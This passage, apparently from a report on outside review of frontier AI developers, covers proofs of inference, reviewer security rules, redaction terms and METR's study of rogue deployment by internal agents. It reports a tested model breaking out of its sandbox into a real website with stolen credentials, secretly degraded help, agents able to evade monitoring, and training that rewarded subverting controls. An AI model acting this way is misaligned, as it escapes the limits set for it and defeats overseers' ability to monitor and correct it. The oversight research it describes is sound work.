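2. It runs the model on the question and keeps the intermediate values of the calculation.
3. It expresses the calculation as equations between those values, and commits to the values.
4. A hash of the commitments picks random points at which to test the equations. The developer can't predict the points before committing, and the mathematics spreads any error so widely that a false calculation fails almost everywhere. Random masking keeps the tested values from revealing the weights.
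5. The developer sends the proof. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the answer can check it on an ordinary computer.

The developer has to see the question to do the calculation, so a zero-knowledge proof of this kind hides the model from the reviewer but not the test from the developer. An enclave is meant to hide both.

Until recently, the main objection to cryptographic proofs was their computational overhead. In 2024, zkLLM handled models of up to 13 billion parameters, at just under 15 minutes per answer. In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues) still called the overhead of existing proofs prohibitive, and Bicakci agreed in April.

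On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves that answers came from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic built it with EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic figures reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second. Preparing the model takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests.

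*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another system from November, which handles much longer texts from a smaller model but doesn't hide the weights. The two systems compare as follows.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them used for each token | 32 billion parameters, all used for each token |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
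| Cost of proving | 70 to 95 times the GPU time of processing the same text | 41 to 50 times the time of computing the same tokens |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor core or thread | About 21 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| Secrecy of the weights | Hidden, but the architecture isn't | About 20,000 proofs would reveal them |

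Neither overhead would prevent an evaluation. Even if each of the 200 questions and its answer filled FlashProve's whole limit, one H100 could prove them all in about half an hour. A 70-fold overhead on every customer's reply would be much harder to justify. The 1,024-token limit is a bigger problem than the overhead, because a model that reasons at length before answering soon exceeds it.

Anthropic's default setting also proves less than the phrase "proves the answer" suggests, because it checks only one token per request. An optional setting checks every token of a reply with no measurable loss of speed, but by a looser standard. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, adds that a reply someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. In a virus test, a developer could cut off an answer just before the dangerous step. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the point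 where it stops.

### The stand-in problem

Both systems prove computations by a modified version of the ordinary model. AI models normally use floating-point numbers, and rounding varies slightly with the hardware and the number of requests handled at once. A proof requires one exact answer, so both systems convert the model to whole numbers. FlashProve also makes the model choose the most likely next token every time, while commercial models usually choose with some randomness.

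The whole-number model's choices soon differ from the ordinary model's. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinarily generated replies with the whole-number model's top choices, and none matched at every position. For the main model in Solberg's tests, the whole-number version had a different top choice for the next token about 14% of the time.

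This may matter less for measuring ability. On a standard knowledge test, another of Solberg's whole-number models scored 80.4%, against 81.8% for the original. A reviewer could reasonably use it as a stand-in for assessing what the original knows. But a developer can't present the stand-in's exact answers as its product's answers unless the stand-in is what it sells.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the stand-in by proving random samples of the ordinary calculation, allowing for rounding. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its main complete proofs cover models of at most 4 billion parameters. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but it isn't enough for a virus test, where changing one temperature or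 ingredient can make a dangerous answer useless.

### What a valid proof leaves open

At best, these methods show that a specific model took a specific test and got the reported score. The chip will sign that score even if the 200 questions test textbook knowledge and the danger lies in laboratory skill. Secrecy also makes bad tests harder to catch. A developer who can read the questions has a strong incentive to object to unfair ones, but when the test runs in the enclave, only the reviewer and the regulator know the questions. The public then depends on the reviewer's competence even more than in an ordinary review.

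The methods also don't show that the testers got the model's best performance. A low score caused by a weak prompt still gets a valid signature. Testing a helpful-only version is a better approach, but if the developer trained that version separately, it has different weights from the product and therefore a different hash. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that their preparation step could include further training inside the enclave, which would let the chip attest that the helpful-only model came from the released one.

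Anthropic lists checking that customers get the tested model among FlashProve's uses, and it mentions "tooling for auditors and regulators" in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). An evaluator could compare the fingerprint from the test with the fingerprint in the proofs attached to live answers. This works only if the developer attaches those proofs, and Ticong found no announced plan to build FlashProve into Anthropic's commercial services.

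A deployed model can have the same weights as the tested one and still behave differently. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable disclosed a classifier on top of the model. If the classifier detected that someone was using Fable to develop frontier language models, the system would give worse help without telling them. A test that never triggered the classifier would miss this, even if the developer could prove that the score was genuine. An enclave can at least include such filters in the software it measures.

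Nor can any proof about the released model reveal that the developer has a more capable one in internal use.

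## What security rules bind reviewers?

A person still has to read the incident reports and question the engineers, because no chip or proof can do that. That person could talk about what they saw, lose a laptop or get hacked, so developers and governments set rules about who sees which material and what they may do with it. Most of these rules are sensible, but a few also make it harder for reviewers to find things out.

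### Tiers of restricted material

The rules should get stricter as the potential harm from a leak increases, from a contract that could lose the developer some money or bargaining power to a working recipe for a virus that nobody could take back. A reasonable scheme would have roughly four tiers. The rules below for technical secrets are close to what OpenAI does in its pilots. The rest are a sketch of good practice, not any organisation's official policy.

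| Material | Who may read it | Where, and on what device | What the reviewer may copy | When the reviewer destroys copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business secrets, such as contract terms or a draft report | The reviewer's project team | Any private place, on a laptop the reviewer's organisation manages | Working copies, in the project's own folder | On an agreed date, such as a year after publication |
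| Technical secrets, such as training code | Named people whom the developer has vetted | The developer's offices, on the developer's devices | Notes, once somebody has checked them for secrets | When any dispute about the report is over |
| Hazardous detail, such as usable answers about growing a virus | Named specialists who need that exact item | A locked room, on a computer with no network connection | Scores and a harmless summary | Not applicable, since the hazardous text never leaves the room |
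| Classified information | People with the right clearance and a need to know | A government-approved site, on government-approved equipment | Only what the government releases | When the government's rules require it |

The tiers should apply to individual passages, because a cautious developer will otherwise put everything in a stricter tier than it needs. If a whole chapter goes into the locked room because two paragraphs contain hazardous detail, the biologist in the virus example may spend much of the two weeks travelling to the room.

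If the biologist and the developer both delete all 200 answers the day after publication, nobody can recheck the conclusion when a critic raises a good objection. It's better for the reviewer to delete the copies and the developer to keep the originals, with published hashes so that a later reviewer can tell whether anyone has changed them.

### METR's rules for its own staff

METR (2026) said in a February post that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. It puts the level at the start of Slack channel and document names so that nobody has to remember it.

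METR applies its strictest security rules to unreleased models. When it gets access to one, it makes up an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Only the researchers on that evaluation can query the model or read its answers, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code.

New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in one-to-one mock interviews. METR also warns them about leaks that most people wouldn't think of. For example, a meeting's title can appear on the display outside the room, and a forecast on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. Even truthfully denying access to a model can be a leak, because if staff deny having access to five models and go quiet about a sixth, the listener can guess that they have access to the sixth.

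Under METR's technical rules, most services accept logins only from approved devices, METR's computers run only approved applications, and some sensitive files can be decrypted only on authorised machines. The post describes in detail who may read what and on which device, but it has no rule on when METR destroys a developer's material, which a developer would surely want to know.

METR's rules bar staff from commenting on developers based on non-public information. Outside official communications, staff should also avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no lab has a model close to doing a certain task. That's fair, because rivals learn a lot from such a remark when the speaker may have tested the unreleased models. But it means that the outsiders who know most about a developer say very little about it in conversation, so the public depends on their official reports.

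In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that it considered near misses. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. A bug in the app, which the researcher had built largely with AI, disabled the login without warning. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key it used to query public models, and ran up about $600,000 of usage over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations normally use very large amounts of computing and partly because the model developer had donated the credits, so no bill arrived. As far as METR can tell, the attacker obtained no confidential information, since the researcher had no access to sensitive models or data.

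The May incident came closer to a breach. METR accidentally exposed a way to query unpublished data through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly included some sensitive output. Attackers who were probing METR's systems at the time tried that entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. An independent security researcher reported it to METR, which has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal ones.

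Developers have reason to worry about reviewers' security. METR holds secrets from several competing companies, which makes it an attractive target, and as a nonprofit it can't spend as much as OpenAI can on defending itself.

### Rules inside the developer's offices

AI companies protect confidential material by having outside reviewers work on company equipment, sometimes only on company premises. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. Both researchers were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo's team also works on OpenAI's equipment, and METR's six people at Anthropic use Anthropic's hardware in its offices. Reuters reports that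 Anthropic withholds legally privileged material, customer data and the model's architecture from them.

This protects the developer well against a stolen laptop or a hacked nonprofit, but companies can usually see what happens on their own laptops. A developer could watch which files a reviewer opens and guess the finding before the reviewer writes it down. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic does this, but contracts should forbid it. The security team could look for copied files without telling the people under review what the reviewer has read.

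In October, Reuters reported two further measures under discussion, both meant to stop reviewers from taking secrets to rivals. The developer's employees would observe embedded teams, and a reviewer embedded at one lab couldn't work at another at the same time.

The ban on simultaneous work is reasonable for individuals. Even an honest reviewer who worked with OpenAI's training code on Monday and Anthropic's on Tuesday would find it hard to keep the two apart. A ban on whole organisations would be much worse. METR works with both companies, so it would have to drop one of them, and the public would lose one of the few groups that can compare the two. METR already separates its projects internally, which gives the developers most of the protection and does much less harm.

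Requiring an observer to accompany reviewers is harder to defend. An observer might stop a reviewer from photographing a screen, but so would a rule against phones in the room. If a colleague is there taking notes, an engineer is unlikely to admit that the team ignores its alarms. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, which would be impossible if an observer followed reviewers everywhere.

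Reviewers also need rules for the models they test. OpenAI describes outside evaluations in which its models had to find hidden information by exploiting weaknesses in a simulated environment. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one. It also found and used credentials for the site, according to an investigation by the security company Irregular. Reviewers can cause this kind of damage even if they keep every document secret, so somebody should check the test environment before the model runs.

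### The reviewer's own secrets

Reviewers also need to keep some information secret from developers. For example, when the biologist tests a model over the internet, the developer's servers may record the new questions.

A contract can forbid the developer to log the tests. A common form is zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't store the questions or answers once the model has replied. METR mentions using it with some otherwise public models. A good guarantee would also forbid the developer's staff to watch the tests live, ban training on them and list any exceptions. The reviewer mostly has to trust the developer to comply, because checking would mean inspecting its servers.

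For dangerous subjects, there's also a decent argument against such a guarantee. The biologist's questions look just like those of someone who wants to make a virus. If a thief stole the biologist's access key to a helpful-only model, as somebody stole METR's key to public models, the developer would need logs to find out what the thief had asked. As a compromise, the developer could record when and how much the biologist uses the model, but encrypt the contents with a key that only the biologist holds. The two could then open the log together after a theft.

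A sealed enclave makes much of this promise unnecessary, and enclaves have now hosted tests of a commercial model. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused prompts from a safety test suite. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade its run. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts about content harmful in Singapore. But the enclave was Google's, so a developer's physical access to the hardware is still a concern.

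Reviewers who work on a developer's laptops can hide very little from the developer. They could at least write their test questions elsewhere and bring them in on the day of the test, which would prevent the developer from preparing for them.

### Tests that need a security clearance

Some tests require knowledge that most of a developer's staff are not legally allowed to have. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA's experts know which facts are secret, so they can tell whether a model has pieced one together.

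According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, NNSA tests the model for nuclear risks and Anthropic runs no such tests itself. To protect nuclear secrets, NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance, from which it learns roughly how concerned to be and what to fix. Anthropic doesn't publish the results, so the public learns only that the tests took place.

Anthropic was able to disclose more about the remedy. In August 2025 it announced that it had developed a classifier with NNSA to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests, and Anthropic had already begun running it on conversations with Claude. This information is useful, but it doesn't show how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons, because a filter can be equally accurate whether the model it is used with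 is dangerous or harmless.

Readers have to trust both NNSA's experts and Anthropic's account of what those experts said. NNSA could remove the need to trust Anthropic's account by publishing a short statement of its own. It could name the model version it tested, give the dates and say whether Anthropic had acted on its guidance. This seems unlikely to reveal a nuclear secret.

A developer can also decline to take part. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as among the first to enter voluntary agreements with US and UK government testers. If a developer left such an arrangement after a bad classified result, outsiders would see that it had left but probably wouldn't know why.

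### Reporting the flaws a reviewer finds

Reviewers often discover flaws that the developer doesn't know about, and must decide whom to tell first. Transluce treats security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws differently. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also give malicious people real help in causing harm soon, and have a specific technical fix that the developer can feasibly make. Ordinary software holes qualify, as do the most severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Most other problems, such as a model recognising that it is being tested, are behavioural flaws.

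The distinction makes sense because secrecy helps mainly while somebody is fixing the problem. If the biologist finds a phrase that gets a released model to explain how to grow a virus, the developer should hear first, since it may be able to block the phrase before criminals learn of it. If the biologist finds that the model manipulates lonely users, there may be no fix, because nobody knows how to train the behaviour away. Delaying disclosure then protects the developer's reputation and leaves users with a product they might have avoided. So for behavioural flaws Transluce considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether silence helps the public.

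A developer would usually prefer flaws in its models to count as security vulnerabilities, because it then generally gets advance notice. But a security vulnerability must have a specific fix, so it is hard to extend the category to a model that merely flatters people.

Transluce never publishes some details. It may withhold information that would mainly help attackers, especially about open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer can't patch after release. It may also withhold some of the prompts that trigger a flaw. A developer that had the whole list could block those exact prompts and announce a fix, so Transluce uses the withheld prompts to check whether the wider problem is gone. Someone should also check fixes in embedded reviews. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities from their summer review that affected its production safeguards,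 but in October the two groups said they hadn't verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported.

Transluce's 60-day limit on waiting to disclose a vulnerability publicly doesn't cover unreleased models, which embedded reviewers spend much of their time on. The public needs a warning less urgently when it can't use the model, but without a deadline a developer could leave a flaw unfixed until after the launch. A contract could require the developer to fix or disclose every reported vulnerability before release.

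### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer's own staff also need to know what they may tell a reviewer. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers who later criticised its pilots. The company accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by passing material to an outside safety organisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Early reports didn't identify the material or the organisation.

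On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders defended firing three safety researchers in a note printed in The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They wrote that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also alleged a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' published open letter, and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

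Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI brought up their contact with reviewers. Korbak, who had dealt with METR over the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, as reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

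They say OpenAI told them this, but they don't think it's the real explanation. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI may have evidence of a serious leak that it can't describe without repeating the leak. But it could publish the policies it calls clear, without personal details, and let people judge whether someone in Korbak's job could have followed them. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI's reply didn't make clear whether it had ever told the three what the additional breach was. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. In OpenAI's favor, it signed a new agreement with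 METR in November, though a narrow one.

The firings can frighten other employees whether or not they were justified. An engineer who hears that a colleague was fired over how he talked to METR, and can't find out what he said, will sensibly say as little as possible to the next reviewer. Wang drew the same lesson for her former colleagues: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". If OpenAI had good grounds, it has even more reason to explain the rule, because its silence also discourages employees who have done nothing wrong from talking to reviewers.

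### When rules deter candour

Security rules that control where material goes protect a developer without hindering the review much. Locked rooms, codenames and managed laptops mostly work this way. People are less likely to speak candidly to a reviewer when the rules let the developer find out who said what. Apollo, for example, must involve OpenAI when somebody who isn't on the approved list approaches it, which discourages candour.

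Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI provides a company attestation (a formal statement that the fact is true) or Apollo can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so, as thezvi reports. The restriction is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge. But to get the attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and if only four people work on the system, their manager can probably guess who said it.

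Developers could keep nearly all of the protection that security rules provide and lose much less candour from staff. They could give staff a written list of what can be shared with reviewers. They could let reviewers interview whomever they like in private and keep their notes on paper in a safe the developer can't open, instead of on a company laptop. Reviewers would still have to show a security officer anything they wanted to take out of the building. When a developer suspects an employee of telling a reviewer too much, someone outside the team under review should decide the case and give the reasons in writing. Whistleblower law may help an employee who goes to a regulator, but an engineer who answers a reviewer's question mostly needs the employer's promise not to punish them for it.

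## Who decides what is published?

The contract determines who can change a reviewer's conclusion before publication. Developers have a fair reason to want a say, because a reviewer may not realise that a sentence reveals a trade secret or could help attackers find a weakness. But a developer that can make changes can also remove a sentence merely because it is embarrassing.

Suppose the biologist in the virus example thinks 30 of the model's 200 answers would get an amateur past a step where amateurs usually get stuck, but the developer marked nearly all 200 as failures. What the public learns about those 30 answers depends on the contract.

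### Five degrees of control

A developer has the most power over publication when reviewers need its approval for the whole text. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints extracts from such contracts, which let reviewers publish their work only after submitting it to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". OpenAI said it checked for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular all published reports after such checks. But the extracts don't oblige OpenAI to approve an accurate report that contains no confidential information. Under these terms, a developer could refuse to let the biologist publish, or keep asking for changes until months after the launch. The contract's own terms were also confidential, so a reviewer with a blocked report couldn't freely explain why nothing had appeared, and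 readers couldn't tell whether a report had been blocked or no review had taken place.

Under a milder arrangement, the reviewer needs the developer's approval only to publish confidential facts. The biologist could publish the opinion that the developer marked the answers too harshly, but would need permission to give the number 30. The reviewer can therefore publish an unfavourable finding, though perhaps without the evidence that makes it convincing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used this arrangement. How much it protects a reviewer depends on the definition of "confidential". In OpenAI's 2025 extracts, the word covered everything an unreleased model wrote and everything the reviewer made or discovered by using it. With a definition that broad, almost every sentence about an unreleased model needs approval, and the reviewer is little better off than if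 the developer had to approve the whole text.

The contract can instead let the developer redact on listed grounds, such as hazard or trade secrets. The biologist's text is then published in full unless the developer names a ground for removing part of it. The developer could rightly remove the 30 answers as hazardous, but it would struggle to explain why disclosing how many there were was also hazardous. But somebody has to decide whether a ground applies, and if the developer decides alone, it can interpret "trade secret" very broadly.

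If the developer can comment but has no veto, it reads the draft and raises objections, and the reviewer decides what to change. This helps accuracy because the developer may be able to show that five of the 30 answers contain a fatal mistake, while the other 25 still appear in the report. The developer can still influence the wording. For example, the Hugging Face investigators changed their emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented.

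Finally, the reviewer can have full control and publish without showing the developer anything. That gives an unfavourable finding its best chance of being published, but a reviewer working alone may publish something dangerous by mistake, so most would be wise to ask for comments anyway. The developer can also still refuse to invite the reviewer back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A reviewer with no contractual restrictions may therefore still leave out the 30 answers.

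### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". But a month later, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

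Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it.

New evaluators probably make more mistakes, but Anthropic could correct those by commenting on their reports. A right of approval adds only the power to block a report when the evaluator has heard the comments and still disagrees. It also means new evaluators must produce reports that Anthropic approves before they may publish ones it dislikes. This matters for Faculty, an Accenture business, because Anthropic said when it chose the firm that they were still working out how Faculty would report its findings. If Faculty counts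 as new, Anthropic could have a right of approval over reports by an evaluator that already has a conflict of interest.

OpenAI replied that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This is an improvement on November 2025, when OpenAI said that it reviewed and approved publications. However, telling readers how the redactions affected the conclusion would be much more useful than telling them only whether there were major redactions.

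The Reuters account relies on anonymous sources, who may have been trying to put pressure on the companies during a negotiation. It is still fairly credible, because neither reply flatly denied it and OpenAI's contracts had required approval a year earlier. Nothing outside the contracts would have prevented such terms, since the White House Accord calls for independent evaluation without explaining how to conduct it. The researchers' nonbinding open letter, which by then had more than 200 signatures, called for evaluators to control their own findings and be protected against retaliation.

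### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published a report that gives the best evidence so far of what happens when developers can approve the release of confidential facts but not the report's text. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and the pace of progress. METR tested the shared models and some public ones. It also used system cards, other published research and the results of an embedded red-teaming exercise at Anthropic, which an Anthropic employee had initiated separately.

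METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report about the industry. The agreements gave no company the right to approve that report. METR sent the companies a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The report examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence into six key facts under three headings: means (what harmful things the agents can do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked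 the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected that robustness to increase substantially in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

This finding is unfavourable to four very powerful companies and was still published, which counts in favour of METR's arrangement. But an industry-wide finding doesn't hurt any one company much. METR let participants anonymise their information and tried to avoid prominent comparisons between them, so a reader can't tell whether one company was far worse than the other three. The arrangement is still untested on harder cases, such as a finding that a single named company's monitoring doesn't work.

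Until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could also leave the pilot for any reason, and METR would not disclose the departure. This gave each company something close to a veto over its own part of the report. Readers know that four companies finished, but they can't know whether a fifth started, disliked its private report and left. METR did disclose that companies could leave this way, so readers can at least allow for the possibility.

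METR was equally open about redactions. A statement at the top of the report says that the text notes every company redaction important to METR's conclusions. METR decided what was important, and it calls that a subjective judgement. It left out "a number of interesting pieces of color" without marking each omission. It also says that it set a relatively high bar for resisting redactions because it needs good relationships with the companies. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Most good editors would cut such a claim anyway. The high bar for resisting redactions is a bigger concern because it affects evidence that METR would otherwise have used.

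METR stands by its conclusions. It calls the pilot's terms a meaningful improvement, since companies previously required it to submit certain reports for approval. But it says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Publication terms in OpenAI's pilots

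OpenAI's November 2026 pilots mostly allow redaction on stated grounds. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training encouraged models to subvert controls and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether anybody could detect the reasoning behind subversion. According to the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

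That clause prevents only the most obvious abuse, because a finding can be both unfavourable and confidential, and a company that wants to hide an embarrassing finding is unlikely to give embarrassment as its reason. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them is a stronger protection. Apollo could write: "We found that training sometimes rewarded subversion. OpenAI removed the transcripts that show this, so readers can't check how serious it was." OpenAI would then have a reason to redact as little as possible, because readers may imagine transcripts worse than the real ones. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency" rights and describes OpenAI's agreement to them as an essential part of the pilot.

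What employees say still needs independent proof or a company attestation. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend and Apollo confirms this in the logs, it can report the gap as its own finding. If Apollo finds no proof and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report only the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for providing such attestations.

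Attestation has some advantages over quoting an anonymous engineer. Someone at OpenAI has to check the fact, and the company will look much worse if a formal statement turns out to be false. But OpenAI has the least incentive to attest to the most damaging facts, and it may also refuse for innocent reasons, such as the engineer being wrong. Reporting a refusal is therefore more useful the more specific Apollo can be. Readers learn a lot from "OpenAI declined to confirm whether monitoring ran without interruption in October" but almost nothing from "OpenAI declined one attestation."

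Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". The second category could include nearly everything Transluce sees on site. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee receives the complete findings and can compare them with the published report, but the published terms don't require it to tell the public about any differences.

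A stricter limit applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one, but the agreement prevents it from publishing any results about them. If it finds that OpenAI's tests catch deception in the released models but miss it in the internal one, its public report would make the tests look better than they are, even if every sentence in it were true. Transluce has announced the restriction in advance, so a careful reader will know that this could happen, but someone who sees only a headline about the report probably won't.

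The restriction is hard to justify on security grounds. METR published conclusions about internal agents in May, with OpenAI among the participants. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's August risk report describes an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic has no plans to release. For a model that is never released, a ban that lasts until release is permanent. OpenAI says, in a post quoted by ITPro, that public reporting from independent assessments can show people how labs evaluate and manage risks. Some of those risks come from internal models. OpenAI could let Transluce publish a general result, such as "the tests missed deception in one internal model", and keep the model's name and abilities secret.

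None of these terms helps if a report comes out too late to matter. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports from the evaluators at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate disputes. With a fixed schedule, readers can tell when a report is late and ask why.

### How to check a redaction

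A reader can't see what is under a black bar, but can check how the developer and the reviewer handled it.

The easiest check is whether the report shows where material was removed. A black bar shows the place and rough length of a removal, but if the reviewer deletes a paragraph and edits the surrounding text to hide the gap, nobody outside will notice. A good report marks each removal and gives the reason beside it, for instance "two sentences, hazardous detail". Readers can then notice when a reason doesn't fit the subject. Removing hazardous detail is to be expected in a chapter about viruses, but the same reason would seem out of place beside half a page removed from a discussion of how many people work on monitoring.

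It also helps to know who has read the full text and exactly what they vouch for. When METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it promised an updated review if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. The promise matters because approving a draft does not mean approving later cuts. "We would reach the same conclusion from the public text alone" is also a much stronger assurance than "We do not object to the redactions", which may mean only that the reviewer found the redactions tolerable.

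Reviewers could also publish counts of the redactions developers request. A biologist reviewing an evaluation might report that the developer asked to remove 25 items, that 18 were plainly hazardous, that the two sides replaced five with a harmless summary, and that the developer insisted on removing the other two over the biologist's objection. Those figures would not help anyone make a virus, and readers could see from them how often the developer overruled the reviewer, which they could not learn from a phrase like "some redactions".

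The developer could publish a hash of each removed passage, with a random number added as before, and a date for reconsidering the removal. Once it had fixed a jailbreak or a trade secret no longer mattered, it could release the passage, and anyone could confirm that it was the original. Anthropic already does this with write-ups of weaknesses in other people's software. A company that expects readers to see a passage in two years will be more reluctant to label it hazardous just because it is embarrassing. Passages that remain dangerous would have to stay secret, so the public would still depend on someone who had read them.

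### The incident that Claude wanted published

Claude's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report publicly disagrees with a redaction, which is rare. According to The Next Web, Anthropic completely redacted an incident that Claude judged to be among the most informative about model alignment. Claude thought the company could have published an outline, and wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

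Claude also pointed out that the section it found too reassuring relied on a data-exclusion mechanism that had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into training data. Anthropic said that the section and these failures would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. The incident remained redacted.

A model's opinion isn't a strong reason to override a redaction. Claude may not have known why Anthropic's security staff or lawyers objected to publication, and it could have underestimated what an attacker would learn from an outline. But its claim is specific enough for someone else to test. A reviewer with access to the incident could write the outline and ask a security expert whether any sentence in it would help an attacker. A hypothetical outline might say that a model disobeyed its instructions for several days before staff noticed, and that the company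 has since changed its monitoring. It would leave out which model and system were involved and how the incident happened.

Until someone does this, readers know that an important incident happened but not whether it makes Anthropic's models look safer or more dangerous. The second is more likely, because companies don't often redact good news. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the objection, because outsiders would not otherwise have known how much the redaction mattered.

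### Trade secrets and evidence of risk

Developers worry that reviewers will take secrets to a rival and that a published report will reveal them. Editorial control does not address the first risk, because a reviewer can tell a competitor about a training method without publishing anything. Vetting, managed laptops and rules about working for two companies at once protect better against that risk.

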